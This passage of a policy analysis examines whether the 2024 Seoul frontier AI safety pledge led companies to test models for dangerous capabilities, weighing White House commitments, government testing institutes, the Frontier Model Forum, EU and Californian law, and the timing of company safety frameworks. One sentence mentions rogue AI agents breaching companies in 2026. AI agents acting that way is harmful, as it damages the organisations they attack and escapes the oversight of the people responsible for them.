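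The pledge and the code are closest in wording where they discuss outsiders. In AGORA's copy of the pledge, companies' approaches should be transparent to "external actors, including governments". The code uses the same phrase when it requires a framework to describe whether, and how, such actors influence the decision to go ahead with a model. Like the pledge's clause on outside involvement, this requires disclosure without making the involvement compulsory. Both also call for clear roles and sufficient resources inside the company. These similarities are consistent with the drafters having used the pledge, but the phrase is ordinary, and clear roles and resources are standard in any kind of risk management.

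The rival explanation is that the pledge and the laws resemble each other because both copied the frameworks that companies had been writing since 2023. The parts of the code that matter most for testing are its requirements for capability thresholds and for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full abilities. The pledge requires neither, but METR reported in August 2024, before work on the code began, that all the company frameworks it had studied included both. The code's drafters must therefore have found these ideas in the frameworks or in the research behind them.

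Before Seoul, the British government had already asked companies to publish their AI safety policies, a request that appears in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. CSIS thinks the pledge's light touch probably reflects negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit. On this account, the pledge was mostly a summary of what the leading developers already did or were willing to do. Lawmakers who wanted to know about industry practice could have asked the companies directly, and the EU's drafters did invite companies to a workshop.

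*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company frameworks with the code and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. This fits the rival explanation, but it doesn't establish who copied whom. By 2025 many companies had written or revised their frameworks since the Seoul summit, and some had drafts of the code to work from.

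CSIS prefers a third explanation, which it calls "coevolution". It argues that the pledge, the code and the state laws developed side by side because the same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, welcomed the Seoul pledge, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired one of the code's working groups. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, which rates company frameworks, gives another example in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*. SaferAI helped G42, a Seoul signatory, write its framework, and published a model framework that Campos says the code has largely improved upon.

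The pledge's effect is harder to find because some of the same people worked on more than one text, and they could have proposed the same ideas without Seoul. Bengio would have favoured testing without the pledge. Still, the summit may have given such people an agreed text to cite when companies objected that a rule was too demanding. A record of those arguments would be better evidence than any comparison of the finished documents.

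The pledge could also have influenced the law by changing what companies do, even if the law borrowed none of its wording. The code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available, and it sets a higher standard, the "state of the art", for evaluations. If the pledge led more companies to adopt good testing methods, it would have raised the level that the law now requires. The effect is probably small, because the developers with the most advanced methods had mostly started testing before Seoul. Companies that started later could make an existing practice more widely accepted, but few of them would have improved on the most advanced methods.

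The pledge probably had almost no effect on whether EU law requires testing, and at most a small effect on how the law describes it. It is more likely to have influenced California's SB 53, which resembles the pledge more closely than the code does. Both the pledge and SB 53 have companies publish frameworks with thresholds they choose themselves, and neither names a test. Any influence on SB 53 would also have reached New York, because CSIS finds that the state moved its RAISE Act towards the Californian text. But by the time SB 53 became law, more than two years after the first company framework, twelve companies had published frameworks. California could have turned those into a legal duty without looking at the pledge, and CSIS observes that the state bills that succeeded were those that mirrored industry practice. The best argument that Seoul influenced the law is therefore that some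 of the twelve companies might not have published frameworks without the pledge.

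## What pressure came from Washington, the industry's own forum, customers and investors?

Ten months before the Seoul summit, seven American AI companies promised President Biden's White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Government testing institutes and an industry forum soon made their own requests, and customers and investors may have too. Any of these pressures could have led a company to run capability tests without the Seoul pledge. How likely that is depends on what each party asked for, which companies it asked and when it started asking.

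### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant passages.

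The first commitment was to red-team models, both internally and with independent experts. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to dangers including help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model's ability to control physical systems or copy itself. They also promised to publish reports on their models, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to do so.

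On testing, the White House commitments were more specific than the Seoul pledge, which doesn't define the risks it covers. Computer Weekly's summary of the good practices that companies affirmed at Seoul includes five that were already in the White House text: red-teaming, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, researching risks to society, and using AI on the world's greatest challenges. The part of the pledge that comes closest to requiring a capability test repeated a promise that nine of the sixteen original signatories had made in Washington.

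For those nine companies, the Seoul pledge changed what they had promised to do about a test result more than whether they had promised to test. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compared the July 2023 White House commitments with established risk management methods and found several gaps, including the lack of a pre-release review that depends on the results of the risk assessment. Under those commitments, a company could get an alarming test result and still release the model. The thresholds in the Seoul pledge address this gap.

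The other seven original signatories (G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu) had made no such promise to the White House. If the pledge caused companies to start red-teaming, the effect should be easier to find among them.

The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so a company slightly behind the frontier had not committed to any tests. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. It set up no way to monitor compliance. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they remained in effect after the repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Wang and colleagues class as a mandatory measure.

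Still, the commitments could plausibly have caused testing without Seoul. They named the dangers, they came early, and the government that received them could also regulate the companies and buy from them. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories a year later what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found evidence of red-teaming. By then, two months had passed since the Seoul summit, so the replies alone don't show which promise the companies were keeping, or whether they would have red-teamed without either.

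### Access for government testers

Governments also asked to test models themselves. The UK institute's request at Bletchley Park went to only four companies and carried no penalty, and most of them had still not met it by late April 2024. Its direct effect before Seoul seems to have been small. However, a company can test a model thoroughly in-house without giving outsiders access, so the delay is weak evidence about the companies' own testing.

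Computer Weekly reports that governments at Seoul also agreed to link their publicly backed institutes in an international network. If the network led to more testing, that would be an effect of the summit but not of the companies' pledge.

The US institute, which is housed in the federal standards agency NIST, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they let the institute examine major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

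The agreements came three months after Seoul, but NIST says the evaluations build on Biden's executive order and the companies' commitments to his administration, both from 2023. This is only moderate evidence against a role for Seoul, because an American agency has an obvious reason to credit an American president. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) describes another pressure at the time, a growing push to regulate catastrophic risks, including through California's SB 1047, which the governor had not yet vetoed. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules had reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

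Self-selection is a problem here too, because the institute's first partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, were probably among the companies that least needed a push. Wang and colleagues found that these were the only two of the sixteen White House signatories whose published red-teaming covered every danger on the list by the end of 2024. Such agreements can also increase testing without changing the company's own work, because government staff run the tests. A company that expects government tests may want to find any dangers first, but this is a guess about motives.

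The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the government also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, which could include the EU's rules.

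Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. On the same day, Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK's institute, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes the test of capability better because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judges that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same since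 the Biden years.

Tom's Hardware also wrote that every major American developer now took part, but this overlooked Meta. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, called Meta the lone holdout that June, and *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) also described the pressure on it to join. In August, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* named only the other five as partners, though its list may have been incomplete. Meta had by then made the White House commitments, joined the industry forum and signed the Seoul pledge, but these had not been enough to make it agree to government testing.

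Washington's requests became more specific in the summer of 2026. An executive order in June set up classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to any model that meets the standard before they release it, even to selected partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe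 a further voluntary accord, which followed in September, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

These measures came much too late to explain the first wave of testing after Seoul, but they are a serious alternative explanation for the tests companies run now, especially tests of hacking ability. Outsiders have little reason to attribute a new cyber evaluation in late 2026 to the May 2024 pledge.

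The institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its position has weakened. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three of the institute's senior officials would move there. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the institute had changed its name again, to CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. If the government tests models but doesn't publish the results, outsiders lose one of the few independent records of who tested what.

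OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company that asks for a better-funded tester is doing more than giving in to pressure. It may want the tests for its own purposes, or want its competitors to face them too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models from the start and show a strong commitment to the models' safety, "including through technical and institutional approaches".

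The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets firmer conditions. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It has to show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life and that a review can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

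Both the Forum's membership conditions and the Seoul pledge call for a company to publish how it evaluates serious risks, and under both a bad result can stop a release. A company that wanted to join the Forum would therefore have had reason to do much of what the pledge asks even without a summit. But the conditions are undated, and the Forum may have tightened them after Seoul.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*, the day before they signed the Seoul pledge. The announcement describes the requirements more loosely than the membership conditions do. It says the companies had to be building or deploying frontier models and to have a "demonstrated track record of building safety mitigations into their development process", but does not mention published guidelines or capability tests.

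Amazon and Meta joined the Forum and signed the Seoul pledge one day apart, so timing cannot separate the Forum's influence on them from Seoul's. The two steps may have had a common cause, since a company improving its safety credentials before the summit would have had reason to take both. If the Forum did check their track record, they must have done some safety work before the pledge.

The Forum's members also share what they have learned about evaluating and reducing risks, and on 31 July 2024 the Forum published a brief on early best practices for safety evaluations. A company that had promised to test but didn't know how could find this help more useful than another promise.

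Some of this help may be an effect of Seoul. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum intended its technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and that the Forum describes safety frameworks as the core of the Seoul pledge. This indirect effect is probably modest, because the Forum already existed to promote safety practice before the pledge. In October 2023, Ee and colleagues had recommended that the Forum or NIST establish which safety activities matter most for frontier developers.

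The Forum had direct influence over only its six members, all of which had also signed the Seoul pledge and the White House commitments. Its published guidance could have influenced companies such as Cohere or Mistral, but those companies did not have to meet the Forum's entry conditions.

### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

The best evidence on how these pressures relate to companies' behaviour comes from Wang and colleagues, who checked whether the sixteen White House signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each, judging it by its flagship model and using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two scorers worked separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the full team settled the disagreements.

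The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worse on testing, averaging 35% on the three red-teaming indicators. Seven showed that they red-teamed their models internally and eight that they used outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers. Five companies reported safety evaluations. The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 23% (the paper's abstract has 17%, apparently because it counts Palantir differently).

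Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments, so the scores reflect both what they did and what they chose to disclose.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, but this is largely the same finding because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

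Forum members should score higher even if membership changed nothing, because the Forum was supposed to admit only companies that already took safety seriously. Members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to run tests and write them up. Joining may still have made companies safer, since members share methods and may feel pressure to keep up with one another. Wang and colleagues lean towards self-selection to explain the early signatories' lead. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suggest that the July companies' business practices fit the commitments better.

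Amazon's and Meta's scores don't settle whether the Forum influenced its members or the keenest companies chose to join. The two had been members for only seven months when the evidence period ended, and each scored 67%, while the four founders averaged 78%. The gap could exist because the newcomers had had less time to benefit from membership, or because the keenest companies founded the Forum. Telling these explanations apart would require scores for the same companies from before they joined, but the study scored each company only once.

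The same data show how easily readers could credit the Seoul pledge with effects that had other causes. Wang and colleagues did not compare companies that signed the pledge with those that did not, but their scores allow that comparison.

| Position at the end of 2024 | Companies | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul, in the Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% | 67% |
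| Signed at Seoul, not in the Forum | Cohere, IBM, Inflection | 44% | 11% |
| Neither | Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 39% | 19% |

The nine Seoul signatories averaged 64%, 25 points more than the seven non-signatories. Among companies outside the Forum, the gap was only 5 points, and the signatories did slightly worse than the others on red-teaming.

Three companies are far too few to show that the pledge had no effect, and the evidence stops six weeks before the pledge's deadline. Some companies signed neither and hardly develop models of their own, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would have done without the Seoul pledge. The pledge may also have affected only the largest developers, but the scores could equally be explained by the Forum, the companies' size or their earlier interest in safety.

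Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each part of a commitment, for example six months after making it. One purpose would be to clarify whether the companies had done anything they would not have done otherwise. Nobody required such reports after the White House commitments, and the Seoul pledge doesn't require them either.

### Customers and investors

A bank that builds its services on an AI model, or a fund that owns part of the developer, could lose money if the model causes a disaster, so either could insist on tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that refused could immediately lose the customer to a competitor, whereas breaking a voluntary pledge has no immediate penalty.

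The companies talk as if customers care. When Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum, its general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the company builds AI that delivers "experiences our customers trust". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in May 2026, two years after Seoul, that rigorous testing is "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", according to Fox Business. These are assertions by people whose jobs include reassuring the public, and neither of them named a customer that had asked for a capability test or said when one had.

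What companies publish gives a more useful hint of what customers wanted to know. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. The gap suggests that customers were less interested in dangers than in performance, but this is weak evidence because large customers may receive safety results privately.

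Customers also have reason to care about some tests more than others. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data or open its systems to hackers. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Customer pressure therefore explains security testing better than it explains tests for biological risk, unless customers fear losing a supplier to a scandal.

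Commercial pressure on a developer does not always favour caution. In March 2026 the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, designated the company a supply chain risk because it had refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump and the defence secretary planned to phase out government use of Anthropic's products over six months, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, not about testing them.

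The argument that investors pushed companies to test rests on plausibility. Investors could demand tests through a shareholder resolution, and an insurer could make them a condition of cover. A company's prospectus could list inadequate testing as a business risk. A resolution, insurance policy or prospectus would be hard evidence of influence if it mentioned capability tests and predated the company's first ones. A prospectus written after testing began might simply describe what the company already did.

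Customers and investors therefore remain possible causes of the testing, but there is no good basis for estimating how much of it they caused. Subtracting a guess at their influence from the pledge's effect would be as arbitrary as assuming that the pledge caused all the testing.

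## Does the timing of frameworks and tests point to the pledge?

Outsiders can look up when a company published a document, although they cannot measure how much a customer or an investor influenced the company. The Seoul pledge asked for safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. If the pledge prompted companies to act, their first frameworks should cluster around that date. If EU law did, more frameworks should appear around the final EU code in July 2025 or the start of the legal duties that August.

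### First frameworks, company by company

| Signatory | First safety framework | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Magic, Naver | Between Seoul and 3 February 2025 | After Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | One week before Paris |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days before Paris |
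| Amazon | About 7–9 February 2025 | Just before Paris |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Month of Paris |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Opening day of Paris |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | One day after Paris opened |
| Nvidia | Between 11 February and the end of March 2025 | After Paris opened |
| IBM, Samsung | Document of another kind by March 2025 | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 | – |

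The pledge cannot have started the first two frameworks in the table. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's to eight months before Seoul. Google DeepMind published its framework so soon before the summit that the summit may have influenced the date, but Google is unlikely to have developed its whole approach during a few weeks of negotiation over the pledge's wording.

The February dates come mostly from the companies. Meta (2025) published first, and G42 (2025) followed three days later. Amazon's framework is undated, but its file name suggests 7–9 February. xAI (2025) dated its draft 10 February, and Cohere (2025) announced its framework the next day. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives only the month. An index that METR posted on 8 February includes Microsoft, but this doesn't show that Microsoft had published by then, because the same entry names xAI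 and METR must therefore have edited it later.

The frameworks from Magic and Naver are harder to date. METR's March 2025 list, which is roughly in order of publication, puts both between Google DeepMind's and Meta's. If that order is right, Magic had a framework before the British government added the company to the signatories on 7 February, so signing the pledge cannot have caused Magic to write it, although the example of the companies that signed at Seoul might have.

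Nvidia joined on the same day but published its framework after Cohere did. One version of METR's index includes a framework for Cohere but none for Nvidia. Nvidia had published its framework by the end of March.

Seventeen of the twenty signatories had published no framework before the Seoul summit. Nine of them had published one by the end of March 2025. At least six of those nine did so within two weeks of the opening of the Paris summit, and Nvidia may be a seventh.

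### Could the cluster be chance?

About 45 weeks passed between the Seoul summit and the end of March 2025. The two weeks before and two weeks after the Paris summit opened make up about 9% of that period. If each of the nine late frameworks had been equally likely to appear in any week, an average of 0.8 (9 × 4/45) would have appeared in those four weeks, but at least six did.

There are 84 ways to choose which six of the nine companies publish inside the window. The chance that exactly six do is therefore

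84 × (4/45)^6 × (41/45)^3 ≈ 0.000031

Adding the much smaller chances of seven, eight or nine gives about 0.000033, or 1 in 31,000. If Nvidia also published in time, the relevant figure is the chance of seven or more, about 1 in 745,000.

The odds depend on the period chosen. Companies need time to write a framework, so one was less likely to appear in the summer of 2024 than in the following winter. Suppose instead that all nine frameworks had to appear between 14 November 2024, when the first draft of the EU code came out, and the end of March 2025. That period is about 20 weeks long, so each framework's chance of falling in the four-week window rises to 4/20, or 20%. The chance of six or more falling in it is then about 1 in 330, which is much higher than before but still too low to put the cluster down to luck.

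The companies and governments fixed the centre of the window nine months ahead, so the common objection to such calculations, that people choose the window after seeing where the events fell, applies only to its width. A narrower window would make the cluster look even less like chance, since Meta, G42, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published within nine days.

A more serious problem is that the companies did not act independently. G42 credits METR and SaferAI with supporting its work, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback. If the same advisers were helping several companies, the drafts could have been ready at about the same time. A company that saw Meta publish on 3 February also had a reason not to be the last. The six dates are therefore weaker evidence than six independent dates would be, and the true odds are less extreme than 1 in 31,000.

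### A deadline is not always a reason

The calculation shows only that companies did not publish at random times. The 1 in 31,000 figure is the chance of such a cluster if the dates had been random, not the chance that the pledge had no effect.

The Paris summit could explain why several companies published safety frameworks around the same time, even if they would have written them anyway. It gathered ministers, journalists and competitors in one place, so a company with a nearly finished document had good reason to publish it then.

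Some evidence suggests that the summit attracted announcements from companies that weren't late. Google DeepMind already had a framework but published a new version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened (*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Google either was bringing an old document into line with its Seoul pledge or wanted something new to show in Paris. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its framework in October 2024 and March 2025, but not in between.

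EU law explains the February dates less well. The second draft of the EU code came out 53 days before the Paris summit opened, and the third in March. Nothing on the EU's timetable gave companies a reason to publish that week in February.

No similar cluster followed the EU's dates either. The final code came out in July 2025 and the duties began in August, yet METR's count stayed at twelve for the rest of the year. This is limited evidence against the law's influence, because a company that signed the code could have written its first framework for the AI Office that summer without publishing it.

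Later versions fit the legal dates better. xAI had promised to update its draft within three months, but Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May that it had missed the deadline. xAI (2025) dated the finished version 20 August, more than three months late but only 18 days after the EU duties began. The company issued a new framework on 31 December 2025, just before California's requirement took effect. xAI (2026) then used terms from the EU code in its version of 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission could start enforcing the rules.

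xAI published a draft by the summit's deadline, published nothing by the deadline it set itself, and released the finished document when the law began to apply. One company can't establish a pattern, but others moved at similar times. The current edition of Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) applies from August 2025, and Meta had revised its framework in July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also links the fuller frameworks of five leading developers to approaching American and European deadlines.

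Some revisions don't follow the law's schedule. Anthropic published five versions between February and May 2026 or soon after, more than legal deadlines would explain, and Microsoft published its 2026 version a year after its first. Companies also revise frameworks because their models improve or a review is due. Still, the timing suggests that the pledge had more to do with companies first publishing frameworks, and the law with later revisions.

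### When did companies first report tests?

A framework's date shows when a company described its plans. The date of its first reported capability test is closer to what the pledge was supposed to change, but much harder to establish. The next table covers eight late adopters and counts tests for chemical or biological, cyber or autonomy risks. (Autonomy here includes the ability to do AI research without people.)

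| Company | Earliest dated report | Before Seoul? | Compared with its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | April 2024: weapons and cyber tests of Llama 3 | Yes | Almost ten months earlier |
| G42 | 6 February 2025: cyber, chemistry and biology leaderboard | No | Same day |
| Amazon | 7 July 2025: weapons, cyber and AI research tests of Nova Premier | No | Five months later |
| xAI | 20 August 2025: biology and cyber tests of Grok 4 | No | Six months after the draft; same day as the finished version |
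| Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver | Not established | – | – |

The last row is not evidence that those four companies ran no tests.

Meta's case is the clearest evidence against the pledge having caused testing. When it released its first Llama 3 models, a month before the Seoul summit, Meta said it had brought in outside experts to assess whether the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so the pledge cannot have caused that test. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris deadline, and someone who looked only at the framework might wrongly conclude that the company's testing began with the pledge.

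G42's timing looks like better evidence for the pledge, since it launched its testing leaderboard on the day it published its framework. However, G42 presented the leaderboard as an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models. Such a platform can compare models that are already available, which is different from testing a company's own model before deciding whether to release it. The launch date also doesn't show when G42 built the tests.

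Amazon is the clearest case of a company promising tests and then running them. In its framework, it committed to test before release whether its frontier models could help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and to publish information about the evaluations with each launch. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) then reported tests in all three areas. The team used automated question sets, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

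But Amazon may have started testing earlier. The July paper presents the first comprehensive evaluation of Nova Premier under the framework, so Amazon could have run narrower tests on other models before then. A summary of Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an October 2023 statement of its practices, mentions model evaluation and risk assessment. The summary is machine-generated and does not establish whether those evaluations covered weapons or hacking, so it is only weak evidence of earlier testing for dangerous capabilities.

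Of the four reports with dates, only G42's falls within two weeks of the Paris summit. The reports don't show the cluster seen in the frameworks, but four cases are too few to rule one out. Amazon's report came three days before the final EU code, and xAI's came 18 days after the EU duties began. This timing is at most weak evidence for the influence of EU law, because the EU timetable had so many dates in 2025 that a report could easily fall near one by coincidence.

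The pledge could also have caused testing without the tests clustering around the same date. It set a date for the framework, but companies promised to assess risks before each deployment, and they release models at different times. A fairer check would be whether each company ran more tests on the first advanced model it released after signing than on the model before.

### Publication without testing

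Several companies published frameworks that required little immediate testing. xAI's draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it required no tests of models xAI had already built or was building. Nvidia wrote that it was not developing frontier models. G42 planned to put its framework into effect in three phases, starting with six months to set up the basic structures. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explicitly imposed no requirements on less capable models, which the company governs through a broader programme.

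These limits mean that a company could meet the February deadline without changing what it tested that month. They can still be sensible, because an expensive biology trial would be wasted on a model that struggles to write an essay.

METR's count of what the twelve frameworks contain shows a similar gap. The table uses the December 2025 edition and splits the count between companies that had a framework before Seoul and those that adopted one later.

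| Element of the framework | Published before Seoul (3) | Late adopters (9) | Total (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Intention to bring out a model's full capabilities | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Among the late adopters, only Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft had all three. So more than half of the frameworks the pledge could have prompted lacked at least one basic part of a serious testing plan.

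In both March and December 2025, METR counted nine companies whose frameworks included commitments on evaluation timing, but Meta had replaced xAI by the December count. Meta's later framework added a commitment that its original lacked, while xAI's final version dropped one that METR had found in the draft.

Even a framework with all three elements does not prove that a company ran the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the same twelve companies, found that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

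### What each side can make of the dates

Defenders of the pledge can reply that companies often intend to do something but never do it, and that a public deadline gets them to act. Microsoft and Amazon fit this description. In 2023 both described their safety practices for the British government, and Microsoft (2023) linked many of them to its White House commitments. Neither published a framework with capability thresholds until the month of the Paris summit, well over a year later. By then they already had Anthropic's example, and governments had been making requests since 2023, so the deadline is the most obvious change.

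The deadline also gave other people a reason to help. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson wrote *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* for the British government's institute as guidance on the frameworks companies had promised at Seoul. A safety team that had wanted a framework for years could now tell its managers that the company had promised one by February, and point to guidance on how to write it.

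Those who credit EU law can answer that a company preparing for the August duties would have had much of the material for a framework ready by February. Publishing it in Paris would have taken little extra work and earned the company credit for keeping a promise. Its framework would then have the same date as one written only because of the pledge.

This explanation works best for companies with substantial frameworks, such as Amazon and Microsoft. It works badly for xAI, whose draft covered no existing model and so would have been of little use for showing compliance with the law or for guiding the company's own safety team. xAI most likely published the draft on the opening day of the summit because a document was due. This framework, the thinnest of them, is therefore some of the best evidence that the pledge caused publication, but it shows the least about testing.

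If the EU duties would have produced the same frameworks on 2 August 2025, the pledge brought them forward by about 25 weeks, counting from the opening of the Paris summit. The pledge may have brought publication forward by longer, because the EU code did not require companies to publish their full frameworks. California required this from January 2026, almost eleven months after Paris. Both figures assume that companies would have waited for the law, but a company that already wanted to publish might have done so sooner.

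No similar figure is possible for the tests. Meta reported its first test before the pledge existed, and Amazon and xAI reported theirs in a summer when both the pledge and EU law gave them reason to test.

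## What do companies that faced different pressures show?

In 2025, both the Seoul pledge and EU law gave companies reasons to test, so dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. But not every company faced the same pressures. Meta signed the pledge but refused to sign the EU code, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither. If companies under one pressure are more likely to test than otherwise similar companies without it, that is some evidence that the pressure matters.

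### Comparing changes instead of levels

A straight comparison between signatories and other companies mixes the pledge's effect with self-selection. Statisticians often reduce this problem with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

Effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

The change among non-signatories serves as an estimate of how much the signatories would have changed without the pledge.

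In the invented example used earlier, 16 of 20 signatories ran capability tests and so did 6 of 20 other companies, a gap of 50 percentage points. Suppose that before the pledge, 9 of the signatories and 1 of the other companies ran them. The testing rate then rose by 35 points among signatories and 25 among the others. The pledge's estimated effect is the 10-point difference, or two companies, and the other 40 points of the gap predate the pledge.

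The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group's larger safety teams. It assumes that without the pledge, the share of companies testing would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If the signatories' models were advancing faster, seven more signatories might have started testing anyway, compared with five of the others. The formula would then give 10 points even though the pledge had no effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge, so researchers usually check whether testing changed by similar amounts in both groups in the years before it.

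The formula also requires that the pledge had no effect on companies that didn't sign it. If a non-signatory starts testing because rivals that signed are doing so, the formula counts that change as one that would have happened without the pledge, and the estimate comes out too low.

For AI developers, figures from before the Seoul summit are mostly missing. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once. The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year, but its July 2026 index is the fourth edition, so the first came after Seoul. Researchers can therefore only compare companies' scores with each other and roughly reconstruct who was testing before the summit.

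### Nine companies side by side

| Company | Seoul pledge | EU code | Frontier Model Forum | US institute agreement | Reports chemical or biological tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Member | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Member | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Member (Google) | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Member | None known | Yes |
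| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | No | May 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | None known | No |
| Z.ai | Signed | No public stance | No | None known | No details |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public stance | No | None known | No |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public stance | No | None known | No |

The last column uses evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected on each company's leading model up to 3 June 2026. A "no" means the index lists no published tests, though the company may have run some privately.

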